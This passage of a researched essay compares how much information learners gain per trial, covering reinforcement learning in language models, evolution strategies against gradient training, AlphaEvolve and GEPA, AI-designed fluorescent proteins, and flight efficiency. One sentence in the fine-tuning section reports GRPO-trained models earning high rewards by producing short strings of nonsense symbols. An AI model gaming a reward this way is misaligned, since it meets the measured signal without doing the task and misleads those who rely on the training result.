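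If reinforcement learning transfers so little information, a small add-on to the model should be able to hold all of it. Schulman's team tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Even in its smallest form, with 3 million extra parameters for a model of 8 billion, LoRA did as well as full training when the feedback was whether an answer was correct. In supervised learning on larger datasets, small add-ons did worse than full training, apparently because they ran out of capacity. The result fits the one-bit limit, but it doesn't measure how many bits the models absorbed.

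Ord compared how much information per token is available from pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training with a vocabulary of about 100,000, a token provides at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per episode, which is 0.0001 bits per token if the episode takes 10,000 tokens and a millionth of a bit per token if it takes a million. He concludes that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks provides something like a million times less information per unit of computing than pre-training.

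The gap in what models retain is probably much smaller. Pre-training left at most about 0.002 bits per token in the Llama model. That is around twenty times the limit for 10,000-token episodes and 2,000 times the limit for million-token episodes. Ord warns that his figures are maximums and that a model may learn much less.

### When success is rare

A pass-or-fail reward conveys a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate *p*, the average is

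−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

Suppose a model has to pick one of 1,000 equally likely answers. If it guesses, it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, and a success provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Each of the other 999 attempts rules out one answer and provides 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.011 bits per attempt. If the training data instead include the correct answer, the model gains about 10 bits from it, nearly 900 times as much.

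Labels and rewards should be compared by the average information each provides. A label provides −log₂ *p* bits when it names an answer to which the model gave probability *p*. Suppose a model gives one answer a 90% chance and the only other answer 10%. The label provides 0.15 bits if it names the likely answer and 3.3 bits if it names the unlikely one, for an average of 0.47. The formula for the reward also gives an average of 0.47 bits. Comparing this average with the 0.15 bits from the likely label alone would make the reward look three times better. With two possible answers, labels and rewards are equivalent because being told "wrong" reveals the right answer.

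When there are more than two possible answers, a label gives more information on average than a reward, because a failure leaves more than one answer possible. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three answers and picks among them in those proportions, a label gives an average of 1.49 bits and a reward 0.91.

Rare success causes a practical problem as well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made sixteen attempts at each question, and the program compared their rewards. At a success rate of one in 1,000, all sixteen would fail 98% of the time. Their rewards would then be equal, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, describes a small test comparing labels with rewards. In 60 training runs, models had to memorise a random number, given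 either the number itself or feedback on their guesses. The author reports that the predicted gap appeared.

### Whether this is evolution's limit

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward gains at most one bit per trial, the same limit as selection of the better half of a population. But it isn't limited to about one bit per generation, as asexual populations are. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training program collected 512 episodes before each update and combined their evidence about every parameter, so an update could convey up to 512 bits. In this respect, the training is more like MacKay's population with recombination.

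Unlike selection, a training program can also calculate how each parameter affected the model's choices. This doesn't raise the one-bit limit, but it can help the program use the bit well.

The limit also doesn't cover every kind of reinforcement learning. Schulman points out that a program could also train a model to predict its observations, which could provide many bits per episode. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to imitate the results of its own look-ahead search, so it had a detailed target for every move as well as the result of the game. A grader can also score each step of a solution. Ord mentions scores for partial success, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score, however many digits it has.

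### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has nevertheless improved language models a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that models often make strong gains within ten updates. Ten updates of 512 episodes each provide at most 5,120 bits.

The essay's explanation is that pre-training and rewards provide information about different things. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to a task such as solving an equation, whereas every bit of a well-designed reward concerns success at the task. A model that has already learned most of what a task requires may need only a small adjustment. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning could not practically teach a model English from nothing, because that takes too many bits and a random model would almost never succeed.

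In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show that a very small adjustment can improve a model's performance. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained only 13 new numbers, which a fixed formula turned into changes throughout the network. After reinforcement learning on school maths problems, the model's score rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and anyone with the original model and the formula could use them to rebuild the improved version.

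Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem on each pass, for a total of 90,000 episodes. The model therefore stored at most one bit for every 430 episodes, far below the limit of one bit per episode. With the same 13 numbers, supervised training on worked solutions raised the score only to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

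The team suggests that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to use its limited capacity to store wording as well as method. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to success vary at random between attempts and tend to cancel out.

The model may not have learned much mathematics from those 208 bits. The researchers suggest that it already had the knowledge and only changed its style, for example by writing longer answers. It may also have seen similar problems during pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and smaller models generally needed more than larger ones. The paper also reports a baseline from earlier work in which the same untrained model scored 88% on these problems, so a different way of asking or marking the questions can make nearly as much difference as the training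 did.

The results on more difficult problems are harder to dismiss. Training the 13 numbers on harder maths raised the average score on six tests from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55%. On one set of competition problems, the score went from 30% to 54.5%.

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) compared the parameters of several published models before and after each stage of training. Long stretches of pre-training changed the parameters by more than a third of their overall size, while reinforcement learning changed them by about a thousandth. He then calculated how strongly each change affected the model's predictions, compared with a random change of the same size. The pre-training changes had about the same effect as random ones, while those from supervised fine-tuning had about five times the effect of random changes, and those from reinforcement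 learning had roughly 400 to 1,500 times the effect.

This supports the idea that reinforcement learning makes small, well-aimed adjustments, but a large effect on predictions doesn't necessarily improve them. In Shiromani's supervised runs, the effect per unit of change fell as the parameters moved further, so some of the difference between stages may reflect how far the parameters moved. His reinforcement-learning runs didn't show this decline.

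### What people remember

Psychologists have estimated how much people learn, though they can't control everything a person experiences the way researchers control a training set. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer used memory tests with text, pictures and other material to estimate that people retain around two bits per second. Allowing for forgetting, he put an adult's long-term memory at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model can store 16 to 29 times as much.

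Estimates based on the brain's structure are far higher. In an exercise in his 2003 textbook, MacKay asks readers to compare how much they have memorised with the capacity of a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 connections of two bits each. That capacity is 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 200,000 times Landauer's estimate. The figure of two bits per connection comes from the theory of a single artificial neuron, so the result is only a rough guide to real brains.

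The human genome's three billion bases can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 33,000 times less than the brain in MacKay's exercise. The genome therefore can't specify each connection separately, and general growth rules, chance and experience must determine most of them. We can't infer from this how much of the brain's structure is learned, because a short rule can produce a large, regular pattern of connections.

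In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured connections in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. They estimated that the connections came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per connection. At that figure, MacKay's brain would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. But counting distinguishable sizes, like counting the digits of a model's parameters, measures capacity, and a brain may use much of its capacity to make memories reliable or easy to retrieve.

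Landauer's estimate has the opposite weakness, because it covers what people can show in memory tests and probably leaves out much of what they learn about seeing, moving and judging distances. Other estimates based on behaviour are also small. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an English speaker learns about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly the meanings of words. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) puts the speed of human thought and action at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion.

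People seem to learn more from each word than language models do. If a young adult has heard and read 100 million words, Mollica and Piantadosi's total comes to 0.125 bits per word, over sixty times the Llama model's highest figure per token. Part of the difference is that the model had probably reached its capacity long before its training ended. People also learn words by seeing and handling the things the words refer to.

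### The rates together

In the table, a ceiling is the most a learner could gain, and an amount kept is an estimate of how much the learner retains. The human figure is Landauer's billion bits spread over seventy years.

| Process | Bits | Per | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection in mammals, strict limit | 1 | generation of a whole species | Disputed ceiling |
| Selection of the better half | 1 | child born | Ceiling |
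| *E. coli*, first 2,000 generations | 0.04 to 0.09 | generation of a whole flask | Kept |
| *E. coli*, same period | 3 to 7 × 10⁻⁶ | second | Kept |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 1 | episode | Ceiling |
| Pass-or-fail reward, success 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | episode | Ceiling |
| Pass-or-fail reward, long episodes | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | token | Ceiling |
| Qwen model with 13 trained numbers | 0.002 | episode | Ceiling on amount kept |
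| Predicting text | 1 to 3 | token | Offered by the text |
| Llama model with 8 billion parameters | 0.001 to 0.002 | token | Kept, if full |
| Same model, assuming a 30-day run | 6,000 to 11,000 | second | Kept, if full |
| Human long-term memory | about 0.5 | second of life | Kept |

The ceilings per child and per episode are comparable because each is the most information one trial can reveal. Both are also comparable with the amount of information offered per token, as long as the tokens take similar amounts of computing. The strict limit per generation isn't comparable with a limit per episode, because one generation may include millions of births.

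The three amounts kept per second are only roughly comparable. On these figures, a person gains around 100,000 times as many bits per second as a flask of bacteria, and the Llama model gained 10,000 to 25,000 times as many as a person. But the model's rate is the total for many processors running at once, while the person's is for a single brain. The bits also differ in value. Most of the bacteria's bits specify mutations that helped them grow, while the model's may include the wording of a web page that no one will ask about.

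## Experiments that train the same networks by evolution and by gradients

The bacteria, people and language models in the last table all learned different things, so comparing their rates reveals little about which method of learning is better. A more controlled comparison is to train one kind of network on one task twice, once with an evolutionary algorithm and once with gradient descent. In most of these experiments the task provides only a reward, so the gradient method isn't given correct answers either.

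### Games and simulated robots

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play 51 Atari video games from screen images, and compared the results with published scores for A3C, a reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. The evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

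The evolution strategy needed about three times as much data as A3C, a billion frames of play against 320 million. It used roughly the same amount of computing because it skips backpropagation and doesn't have to learn to predict future rewards. On 720 processor cores, it took about an hour per game, while the A3C results took a day.

The method is fast because the processors exchange little data. Each one can regenerate all the random perturbations from shared seeds, so it only has to send the others its scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, processors exchange whole gradients, with one number for every parameter. Salimans and colleagues needed 11 hours to train a simulated humanoid to walk on one machine with 18 cores, about as long as gradient methods take. On 80 such machines they needed 10 minutes.

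They also compared the methods on six simpler robot tasks, using networks with several thousand parameters, and counted the simulated time steps each method needed. The evolution strategy made a quarter of the gradient method's total progress in fewer steps on all six tasks. To match the gradient method's final performance, the evolution strategy needed seven to eight times as many steps on the two hardest tasks and 0.3 to 1.2 times as many on the others.

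Evolution strategies have an advantage when episodes are long. A policy-gradient program explores by choosing actions at random, and the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions because the reward can't be traced to particular ones. An evolution strategy instead changes the network's weights at random once, before the episode starts. Salimans and colleagues varied how often a network playing Pong chose a move, from every frame to every fourth frame, and it learned at about the same speed each time.

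*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a simpler method, a genetic algorithm without crossover, on 13 Atari games. Each generation had about 1,000 networks with over four million parameters each. The algorithm chose the best as parents and added random noise to copies of them. After a billion frames, it beat two gradient methods, A3C and DQN, on six games each, and an evolution strategy also on six. It took about four hours per game on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took 7 to 10 days to process 200 million frames.

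These score comparisons are rough because the competing methods' scores came from earlier papers, with different amounts of play and, for A3C, different starting positions. Luck was also enough to do fairly well at some games, so results on those games are weak evidence of how well a method searches. The genetic algorithm beat DQN's final score on two games after a single generation, and random search beat A3C on six of the 13.

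The evolved networks also contained little information for their size. Such and colleagues could store each one as a list of random seeds, with up to 28 bits for each mutation in its ancestry. After the longest run, of 1,834 generations, a network with four million parameters took up at most about 6.4 kilobytes. Selection supplied only part of that information, since choosing one of 1,000 networks provides at most 10 bits per generation.

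### The same path at a different speed

Selection on random mutations can follow the same path as gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that if the mutations are very small, the network's weights change as they would under gradient descent with random noise added, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent without the noise. Their simulations showed a similar match for larger mutations, in both shallow and deep networks.

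This happens because, over a short distance, the error changes like the height of a tilted plane. Selection favours mutations that point even slightly downhill. Their sideways parts are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out on average.

But each mutation moves a network almost entirely sideways. Suppose a program keeps every mutation that lowers the error of a network with a million parameters. It needs about 2,500 attempts to move the network downhill by the length of one mutation, and in that time the network drifts about 35 such lengths sideways. So evolution and gradient descent can follow the same route on average and still need very different numbers of evaluations.

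### Fine-tuning language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* compares an evolution strategy with two gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, on seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, compares several attempts at each question. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a model can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by answering 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

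The evolution strategy tested only 30 perturbed copies of the model per round, for 500 rounds. With the same total number of attempts at questions for each method, it raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. In most cases it matched their results with less than a fifth of the attempts.

This advantage did not survive a replication. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution strategy against a different implementation of GRPO, on two models and four tasks. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Both papers tested the same two models on Countdown:

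| Model and method | Accuracy in the first study | Accuracy in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the replication reports the best accuracy reached during training. But GRPO did almost four times as well on Qwen in the replication and more than twice as well on Llama, while the evolution strategy changed much less. The first study had probably compared its method with a weak version of GRPO. (Abdi and colleagues say the two methods are within three or four points of each other on both models, which overlooks their own 22-point gap on Llama.)

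They also found that the evolution strategy made the model lose some of its existing abilities. During Countdown training, they kept testing a Qwen model on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

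*Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports almost the opposite from an experiment that rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. At about the same reward, the evolution strategy changed the model's output probabilities half as much as GRPO did. Some GRPO models also earned high rewards by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, but no model trained by the evolution strategy did. This experiment used only two training questions and eight test questions, all very easy, and Abdi and colleagues tested only one older skill, so neither result shows how much evolution strategies make models forget in general.

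Later papers still disagree about how well evolution strategies work for large language models. *Hyper-ES* calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for these models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and reports that evolution strategies consistently beat reinforcement learning when a model gets several attempts and only one has to be right. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also claims that evolution strategies solve a broader range of problems than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

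### A million copies at once

Testing many copies of a large model is slow partly because each copy has its own billions of parameters that the processor must fetch from memory. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid this with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each layer's perturbation by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The processor can do the main calculation for all the copies together, using the shared parameters, and add a small correction for each copy. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster.

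Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that such simple perturbations add little noise to the search, raising the sampling variance by only about 0.1% for a layer of this width, as long as the score changes roughly in proportion to the parameters. Their own version tests each perturbation once, whereas EGGROLL also tests its opposite. Given the same training time, their version did better in 11 of 14 settings.

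Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, with GRPO on Countdown, giving each the same time on one graphics processor. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, and GRPO only 64. If every update used a full batch, EGGROLL generated about 630,000 answers in total and GRPO about 59,000, a ratio of about eleven to one.

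The model was also well suited to EGGROLL, because RWKV models need little memory for each answer and so leave room for a large population. On Qwen models, which are transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the time advantage can disappear without enough processors to run many copies in parallel.

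In another experiment, Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The network had six layers and used only 8-bit integers, which makes it hard to train with gradients. With a population of 1,048,576 copies per step, its loss on new text fell to 3.40 bits per byte. It did much worse with a population of two. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent with the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58, but the evolution strategy took around 180 times as many GPU-hours.

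The test used plain gradient descent, which put the gradient method at a disadvantage because developers normally train transformers with more effective versions. Both losses are also poor for a language model, since ordinary file compression needs only about 3 bits per byte for English text.

| Task | Parameters | Data and time, evolution against gradients | Result, evolution against gradients |
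|---|---|---|---|
| 51 Atari games | Not compared | 1 billion against 320 million frames; 1 hour on 720 cores against 1 day | Better on 23, worse on 28 |
| 13 Atari games, genetic algorithm against DQN | 4 million | 1 billion against 200 million frames; 4 hours against 7 to 10 days | Better on 6 |
| Countdown, first study | 0.5 to 8 billion | Equal numbers of attempts | Average gain of 36 against 21 points |
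| Countdown, replication with Qwen | 1.5 billion | Equal numbers of attempts per update | 53% against 56% |
| Countdown, EGGROLL | 1.5 billion | About 11 times as many attempts; equal time | 35% against 23% |
| Predicting text from scratch | Six layers, width 256 | Equal text per step; 180 times the GPU-hours | Loss of 3.40 against 3.58 bits |

### The penalty for many parameters

In theory, a method that uses only scores can need N times as many steps as a gradient method, where N is the number of parameters in the model, unless only a few directions matter. This predicted penalty is relative to a method that can compute the gradient directly, as in supervised learning. In these experiments, GRPO also learns from rewards, which provide at most about one bit per episode. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters with 30 copies per round therefore does not clearly contradict the prediction.

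The model's earlier training by gradient descent also helps, as Malladi and colleagues argued. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that the parameters of large pretrained models are surrounded by many slightly different settings that do better on particular tasks. A program can find some of these settings by making random changes and testing the results, without any further search. Several such models combined matched PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same number of FLOP. Random guessing could hardly match these methods if billions of directions were important to the search.

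According to Dailey and colleagues, an evolution strategy moves a large model about 15,000 units in useless directions for each unit in a useful one. Chance alone would give about the same ratio for 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, since √(7 × 10⁹/30) is about 15,000. The movement in useless directions does little harm as long as the score is nearly flat there. Once this noise is small enough to do little harm, a larger population brings little further improvement, so 30 copies can be enough.

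The useless movement does add up over many rounds. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds that the squared distance a model drifts is within a few percent of the formula for a random walk,

*α*²*Td*/*N*,

where *α* is the step size, *T* the number of rounds, *d* the number of parameters and *N* the population. With the settings in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, each parameter would drift by about 0.002 on average, whatever the size of the model. This may explain the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw, because a direction that is irrelevant to Countdown can still matter for other skills.

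The minimum population size also depends on the reward. Malladi and colleagues needed only one pair of opposite perturbations per step because they scored models by the probability they gave to the right answers, which changes a little with every perturbation. Pass-or-fail scores often stay the same, so most pairs would show no difference. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that training stalls when the population is too small for how finely the reward is graded. It traces the failures to the common practice of rescaling the scores in each round. With two copies, scores of 0.501 and 0.500 become +1 and −1, as scores of 1 and 0 would, so the program takes an equally large step on much weaker evidence.

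These results therefore fit the exception for tasks with a low effective dimension and don't refute the penalty. Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example in 2017. Giving a simple model a second copy of every input doubles its parameters but doesn't make the problem harder. They also got slightly better Atari scores with a larger network.

Training from scratch is a better test of the penalty, because every character of text is a label that gradient descent can use. In this test, the evolution strategy needed a population of a million and 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent, even for a very small model. The ratio of arithmetic operations was probably higher, because a million runs of a network take thousands of times as much arithmetic as sixteen runs with backpropagation, and large populations use a graphics processor more efficiently.

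### Differences from natural evolution

None of these experiments measures how fast natural selection works. An evolution strategy has only one parent, and after each round it combines the perturbations of all the copies in proportion to their scores, moving away from those of the worst copies. In nature, a child has at most two parents, and an animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing, including information about what went wrong. The genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues used is closer to asexual reproduction, but it always keeps an unchanged copy of the best network.

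The networks are also unusually easy to improve in small steps, because engineers designed them for gradient descent. Even so, Salimans and colleagues had to modify the Atari networks, because random perturbations of the originals often produced players that made the same move whatever was on the screen. A mutation in DNA acts through the growth of a whole body, and experiments on networks can't measure how often such changes are useful.

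The success with language models is even less relevant to natural evolution, which had no pretrained model to start from. Thirty copies per round may be enough to improve a pretrained model's arithmetic, but we can't infer from this how many organisms it takes to evolve a brain that can do arithmetic.

### Mutations written by a language model

Some newer programs keep selection but replace random mutation with a language model that proposes changes. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to improve computer programs. It works like this:

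1. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score any program automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs and shows it to a language model, along with other good programs and their scores.
3. The language model writes a change to the parent's code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores the result in the database, which keeps programs that are good but different from each other, and goes back to step 2.

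AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for such matrices was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. DeepMind says thousands of proposals are enough for AlphaEvolve, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions from a smaller language model. The results got worse when the team removed the evolutionary loop, left the background information out of the prompts, or used only a small language model, so both selection and the quality of the proposals helped.

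As a rough calculation, suppose an improvement needs 200 characters of new code, each from a set of 100 possible characters. Specifying that code takes about 1,300 bits. If a language model writes a suitable version once in 1,000 attempts, selection supplies only 10 of those bits, and the other 1,290 come from what the model had already learned about programming. The total would be lower if many different pieces of code worked equally well, but random typing would still almost never produce one of them.

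GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, evolves a language model's written instructions without changing the model's parameters. It runs the model on a few examples and records each attempt, including any error messages. A language model then uses these records to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. If the new version does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on more examples and may use it as a parent. To maintain some variety, GEPA chooses parents from the versions that are best on at least one example, even if their average score is lower.

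In the original tests, GRPO made 24,000 attempts per task. GEPA scored higher with up to 35 times fewer, or about 700 on one task, and most of its attempts were used only to check new versions of the model's instructions. On another task it was ahead by nearly 20 percentage points. GRPO changed the model and GEPA changed only the instructions, so the tests don't compare two ways of training the same parameters. They do show how useful feedback in words can be. If an attempt has 16 steps, a failing grade provides at most one bit, but a message that identifies the failed step provides up to four more and also shows the language model what to rewrite.

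AlphaEvolve and GEPA need few evaluations because they use knowledge that a blind search doesn't have. The number of evaluations doesn't include the computation needed to acquire and use that knowledge. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a change of 1,000 tokens, on top of the computation used to train it. The same 2 × 10¹⁴ operations could run about a trillion of the blind trials in Potter's simulation, at 200 operations each.

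*GAE* (2026) also trains the language model during the search. The model writes a group of children for each parent, and the program rewards it according to how much each child improves on the parent. If the parent scores 70 and four children score 68, 70, 71 and 75, the rewards are −2, 0, 1 and 5. After every group, GRPO uses gradient descent to make the model more likely to produce changes like the fourth, whereas mutations in nature arise regardless of whether they will help.

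## Evolved designs against designs made by people and machines

Natural selection and engineers have sometimes produced designs for the same kind of problem, so we can compare the results. Proteins allow the closest comparison. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so a chain of 229 amino acids has about 10²⁹⁸ possible sequences.

### A new fluorescent protein

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a language model for proteins. During training, the model predicts hidden amino acids in a protein, and hidden codes for its folded shape and function, from the parts left visible. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins. Its training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, one and a half times as much as training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

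The team then used a version with 7 billion parameters to design a new green fluorescent protein, or GFP. Jellyfish and corals make proteins in this family, and biologists use them as glowing labels inside cells. The protein folds into a barrel around three amino acids, which react with each other to form the part that glows. A few random mutations usually stop the glow, and protein engineers had rarely changed as much as 20% of the sequence without losing it.

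Hayes and colleagues gave the model seven amino acids and the spatial positions of sixteen, all copied from a variant of jellyfish GFP, and left the rest blank. The model produced 67,000 finished candidates. A program ranked them, and the team used bacteria to make the best 88, choosing some close to the jellyfish protein and some very different from it.

About 17 of the 88 glowed, according to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*. One of these was only 57% identical to the nearest known fluorescent protein. It was 50 times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to reach even that brightness. Starting from this protein, the model generated another 6,300 candidates, and the team tested 90. The best of them, esmGFP, was about as bright as natural GFPs after two days. It is 58% identical to the nearest known protein, from which it differs at 96 positions.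 (EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the company's own announcement, gives 96 tests for each round, which is the number of wells on a laboratory plate.)

Choosing one design out of 88 and then one out of 90 provides about 13 bits of information, far too little to find a working protein among random sequences. *Advancing genetic engineering with active learning* puts the share of sequences that work as proteins between one in 10¹¹ and one in 10⁷⁷. Even at the higher figure, 178 random sequences would have had about one chance in 560 million of including any working protein. Nearly all the information was therefore already in the proposed designs, as it was with AlphaEvolve.

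### What the 500 million years measure

Hayes and colleagues say that making esmGFP was equivalent to simulating over 500 million years of evolution. They compared the GFPs of six coral species in pairs. For each pair, they looked up how long ago the two species last shared an ancestor and doubled that time, because both lineages had been changing since then. They plotted these times against the similarity of the proteins, fitted a straight line that starts with identical proteins at zero years, and read off the time at 58% similarity.

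The figure therefore corresponds to two lineages that separated about 250 million years ago. The known protein most similar to esmGFP, tagRFP, also came from a laboratory. The most similar natural protein is 53% identical to esmGFP, which would correspond to about 560 million years on the same line. Six species are a small sample, and a straight line doesn't account for repeated changes at the same position, which become more common as proteins diverge.

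A more basic problem is that the calculation measures distance, not the difficulty of the search. Each coral lineage already had a working fluorescent protein, and mutations gradually altered it while selection removed those that did too much damage, so the corals did not spend those years looking for a new one. If selection had favoured rapid change, the same distance might have taken much less time. Nature also contains working GFPs that are further apart. The best-known jellyfish protein is only 36% identical to esmGFP.

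Live Science's *New glowing molecule invented by AI would have taken 500 million years* reports a different objection from the evolutionary biologist Tiffany Taylor. She points out that the claim covers individual proteins and leaves out the many stages of natural selection. A coral's GFP has to work in an animal that must survive and breed, whereas Hayes and colleagues only needed theirs to glow in bacteria.

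The experiment does show that a model can propose proteins very different from any known one, and that enough of them work for a few hundred tests to find some. Blind mutation could not do this, because nearly every path of 96 random changes passes through proteins that don't work.

### Directed evolution with a model

In directed evolution, researchers mutate a protein, test the variants, and use the best ones as parents for the next round. Traditional projects need thousands to millions of variants, according to *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE*. In newer methods, a protein language model turns each variant into a list of numbers. Researchers then train a second, simpler model on the tested variants to predict which untested ones will do well, and make only those. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang, Lal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. Frances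 Arnold, who praised evolution's power as an algorithm, is a co-author of the paper.

The best-known example is EVOLVEpro, which Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rapid in silico directed evolution by a protein language model with EVOLVEpro*. They say that ordinary directed evolution often gets trapped at a local maximum, where no small change helps. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* reports that EVOLVEpro improved five proteins with as few as 16 variants per round. *Foundation models in bioinformatics* puts the number of proteins at six and reports a 100-fold gain in the best case.

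A later method concentrates on epistasis. Twenty helpful mutations can be combined in over a million ways but form only 190 pairs. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* (2026) describes training models on about 200 variants, mostly such pairs, to learn which mutations work well together and predict larger combinations. *MULTI-evolve Explorer*, an unofficial summary, lists a 9.8-fold gain for a protein that joins pieces of RNA. For an antibody, it lists binding 2.7 times as strong and 6.5 times as much protein produced. The RNA project also used data from an earlier screen of single mutations, so it relied on more than 200 tests.

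Other gains are smaller. *Protein Language Models in Directed Evolution* reports an enzyme that broke down 1.62 times as much PET plastic after two rounds. *Deep learning-guided dual-fitness evolution of T7 RNA polymerase for enhanced stability* describes an attempt to get an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA to work at 52°C. Twelve single mutations gave 4,096 possible combinations. The researchers tuned a model on the melting temperatures of 54 mutants and tested the 40 combinations it selected. Their median melting temperature was about 5°C higher than that of the single mutants. Combinations of eight mutations were the most heat-stable but lost much of their activity, and the best variant overall had four. At that stage the model had been trained only on melting temperatures, so it could not predict the loss of activity.

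These results come from different proteins and different goals, so they don't give a single figure for how much faster guided evolution is. A fair test would compare directed evolution with and without a model, using the same protein and the same number of variants. *Recent advances on protein engineering for improved stability* describes a study by Wu and colleagues that came close to this. Using existing measurements of how strongly variants of one protein bind to an antibody, they simulated directed evolution both ways, and the guided version reached better variants. They then used the method on a real enzyme.

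Models help less when they cannot predict the effect of a change in sequence. According to *Engineering is evolution*, this is still usually true of the short stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. To design these, researchers mutate a moderately good design and select the best variants. They can often test enormous numbers of variants at once, in which case a single generation may be enough.

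### Flight

Few people have compared engineered and natural designs outside biology with a common measure. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, did so for flight, as a clue to how artificial minds might compare with evolved ones. It measured distance per unit of energy, then multiplied this by the flyer's mass to get a second measure that doesn't put heavy flyers at a disadvantage. The table gives average estimates for some of the flyers. I corrected the last one, as explained below.

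| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model aeroplane | 0.12 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, as published | 112 | 1,490 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, one battery charge per day | 1.8 | 24 |

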